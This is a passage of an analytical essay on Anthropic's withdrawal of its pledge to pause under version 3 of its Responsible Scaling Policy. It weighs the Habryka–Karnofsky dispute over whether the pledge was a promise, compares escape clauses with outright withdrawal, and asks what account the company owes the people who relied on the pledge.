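Anthropic's other main reason, which doesn't depend on rivals, is that the old rules distorted its judgement of risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that staff had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have meant enormous expense or a long pause. The evidence was often vague enough to let them avoid it. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still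 had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This is a better reason, because a rule that penalises people for noticing danger can make them less safe. But it could equally be a reason to let someone else decide when a model has crossed the line, the remedy that Lord Coleridge's question suggests. Instead, Anthropic mostly removed the penalty. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review.

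Karnofsky also saw no plausible way to have the protections expected at level 4 ready in time without slowing down drastically or pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that the protections would be needed within two years. The research organisation RAND had judged an even higher standard of security "currently not possible". These are good reasons for never having made the pledge but weaker reasons for withdrawing it, because the pledge was to pause if the protections weren't ready.

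### The dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky

Habryka accepts that Anthropic always said it could revise the policy. He objects that people who raised this possibility were dismissed and insulted, and that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the rule whenever the rule becomes inconvenient. He considers the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". Hubinger answers that he had only been describing where the policy's lines were, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. His reply fits the words he used in 2023, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, which is a question about what the company will do.

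Karnofsky says he always saw the policy as a first version, and would have wanted a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat it as sacred. He has a good claim to consistency, as Habryka grants, because he didn't work at Anthropic when it published the policy, and his earlier writing about such policies had discussed ways out of them. He also admits that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. When critics said that people had relied on the pledge, he replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, and who had made important plans because of it.

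A LessWrong commenter called aysja wrote that many people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Ruben Bloom, who helps run the forum, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. After it abandoned that commitment, he said, the scaling policy became its main basis for claiming to be safe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether Anthropic had used the pledge to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering binding ones.

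Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3, gave the most useful reply, which Mowshowitz quotes. Thomas said that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though less than the talk about not pushing the frontier. He thought that many employees, himself included, had presented the undertakings as much more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism". This is strong evidence that staff gave such assurances, because Thomas had reason to play them down. The evidence that people relied on them is less specific.

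### What kind of undertaking it was

The published text alone looks like a commitment in Molina's sense, an undertaking that its maker can end openly. Anthropic had said from the start that the policy would change, and had specified who must approve the changes. It announced the withdrawal publicly, and says it did so before the old thresholds forced it to choose. Most of the public never accepted the pledge or gave anything for it, so to them it was closer to a resolution.

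Some people did give something in return for the pledge. Mowshowitz describes the policy as a de facto compromise, in which people who feared AI tolerated Anthropic's progress because the company would stop if it couldn't meet its own conditions. Others joined its staff. Because these people had accepted the pledge, Anthropic owed them at least an open withdrawal and a proper explanation.

Anthropic owed its employees more if its pledge to pause was a promise, because then only they could release it from the pledge. They had some grounds for thinking it was a promise. Anthropic had said it might substantially loosen the policy in one situation, an extreme emergency. Lawyers often infer from a single stated exception that there are no others. But that inference is weaker for employees who joined after October 2024, when Anthropic published a wider exception.

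Private assurances can create a promise even when a written text disclaims one. Suppose a lease lets the landlord raise the rent at any time, but he tells a hesitant tenant that he won't raise it while she lives there, and she signs because of that. A court might enforce only the lease, but most people would say he had promised.

Anthropic's case is harder because the people giving the assurances were employees, who couldn't bind the board. An employee who says "we will pause" can promise only what is in their own power, such as arguing for a pause or resigning if the company refuses. Still, a company that gains recruits and goodwill from what its senior staff say can't disown all of it. Whether Anthropic made a promise to any particular person therefore depends on who said what to them, so Karnofsky was right to ask. Anthropic may have made a promise to some recruits but to nobody else.

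Even without a promise, someone who leads others to expect something should warn them before they are harmed by relying on it. Anthropic treated its staff better than outsiders in this respect. According to Thomas, employees could read early discussion of something like version 3 from January 2025. But in the policy it published that March, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. Someone deciding that summer whether to join the company would have found the old commitment on its website while people inside were already working on its replacement.

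### Escape clauses

A company can avoid much of this trouble with an escape clause, which suspends a pledge in circumstances stated in advance, usually when a rival that hasn't adopted the pledge comes close to building something as dangerous. METR proposed such a clause in 2023, when Karnofsky was helping it develop the idea of scaling policies. METR's clause would let a company continue if other developers' work was unacceptably dangerous and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

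Suppose a careful company reaches a danger threshold on 1 March and needs until 1 September to finish its protections. Its pledge to pause has an escape clause that applies once a rival without equivalent protections is within three months of the same threshold. A second company has made the same pledge without an escape clause, but can withdraw it at any time.

| The rival | Company with the clause | Company that can withdraw |
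|---|---|---|
| Eight months behind, no protections | Must pause until 1 August | May continue on 1 March |
| One month behind, no protections | May continue on 1 March, but must admit that this isn't safe | May continue on 1 March |
| One month behind, equivalent protections | Must pause until 1 September | May continue on 1 March |

When the rival is far behind, the clause still gives the company five of the six months it needs. When a careless rival is close, both companies may go ahead, but only the one with the clause has to admit the danger. The bottom row matters most to the rival, which can hold the careful company to its pause by adopting the same protections. If the company could withdraw at any time, its rivals would have no such reason to adopt them. Stating the condition in advance also lets recruits and legislators decide whether a pledge with that exception is worth anything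 to them.

Escape clauses have weaknesses too. The company using the clause usually judges how close the rival is, and a single careless developer near the frontier can release every company with such a clause from its pledge.

When Anthropic withdrew the pledge, its policy already had an escape clause for the situation it gave as its main reason for the change. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones and Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Karnofsky conceded that it would not obviously have been wrong to keep the old policy until the company needed the clause, but he considered the change urgent. Williams and Freund thought relying on the clause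 would have tempted Anthropic to understate its own share of the risk.

Version 3 keeps some of the openness that the clause required but reverses the burden of proof. Before, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless a careless rival was close. Now its lead obliges it to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. That uncertainty, which led to a pause under the old rule, now leaves the company free to continue. General Groves treated the German bomb much the same way, assuming that Germany was close until somebody proved otherwise.

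### Answering for a change that was right

Even if Anthropic was right to change its policy, it may still owe people an account of the assurance it gave. Habryka thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that abandoning it was correct, but also that people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz agrees that being right to break a promise doesn't excuse a company from the consequences. Similarly, someone who misses a friend's wedding to help at a car crash has done the right thing but still owes the friend an explanation.

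Karnofsky has a serious objection to making those consequences heavy. He argues that if critics treat every loosening of a pledge as dishonourable, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes, and will either keep bad rules or promise nothing. He wants people to judge a change on its merits, without presuming that it is bad because it loosens an earlier pledge. Mowshowitz replies that only public anger enforced the pledge, and that without it a company could gain the benefits of a pledge and drop it as soon as it became burdensome.

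Critics can address both concerns by blaming Anthropic for overstating the pledge rather than for admitting that it wouldn't keep it. The overstatement lasted more than two years, and Anthropic benefited from it throughout. An early admission deserves credit because it gives staff time to leave and legislators time to act. If critics condemn the admission more harshly than the overstatement, they will teach other companies to break their pledges quietly.

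By this standard, Anthropic has given part of the account it owes. It published its reasons in detail, and Karnofsky and Thomas each accepted some responsibility in their own names. But in its announcement the company said the policy had always been "a living document", and didn't mention anyone who had relied on the pledge. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is that companies can't pause alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that would make them pause together. It has since done more of this, in Amodei's autumn essays.

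Anthropic could also make its remaining pledges easier to rely on. Mowshowitz wants its staff to stop saying "committed" when they mean "intending", which would at least prevent the same misunderstanding. A notice period would help more, because Anthropic can currently publish a change to the policy on the day it takes effect. With six months' notice, Anthropic could still change its mind, but recruits, investors and governments would have time to respond before the old safeguard disappeared.
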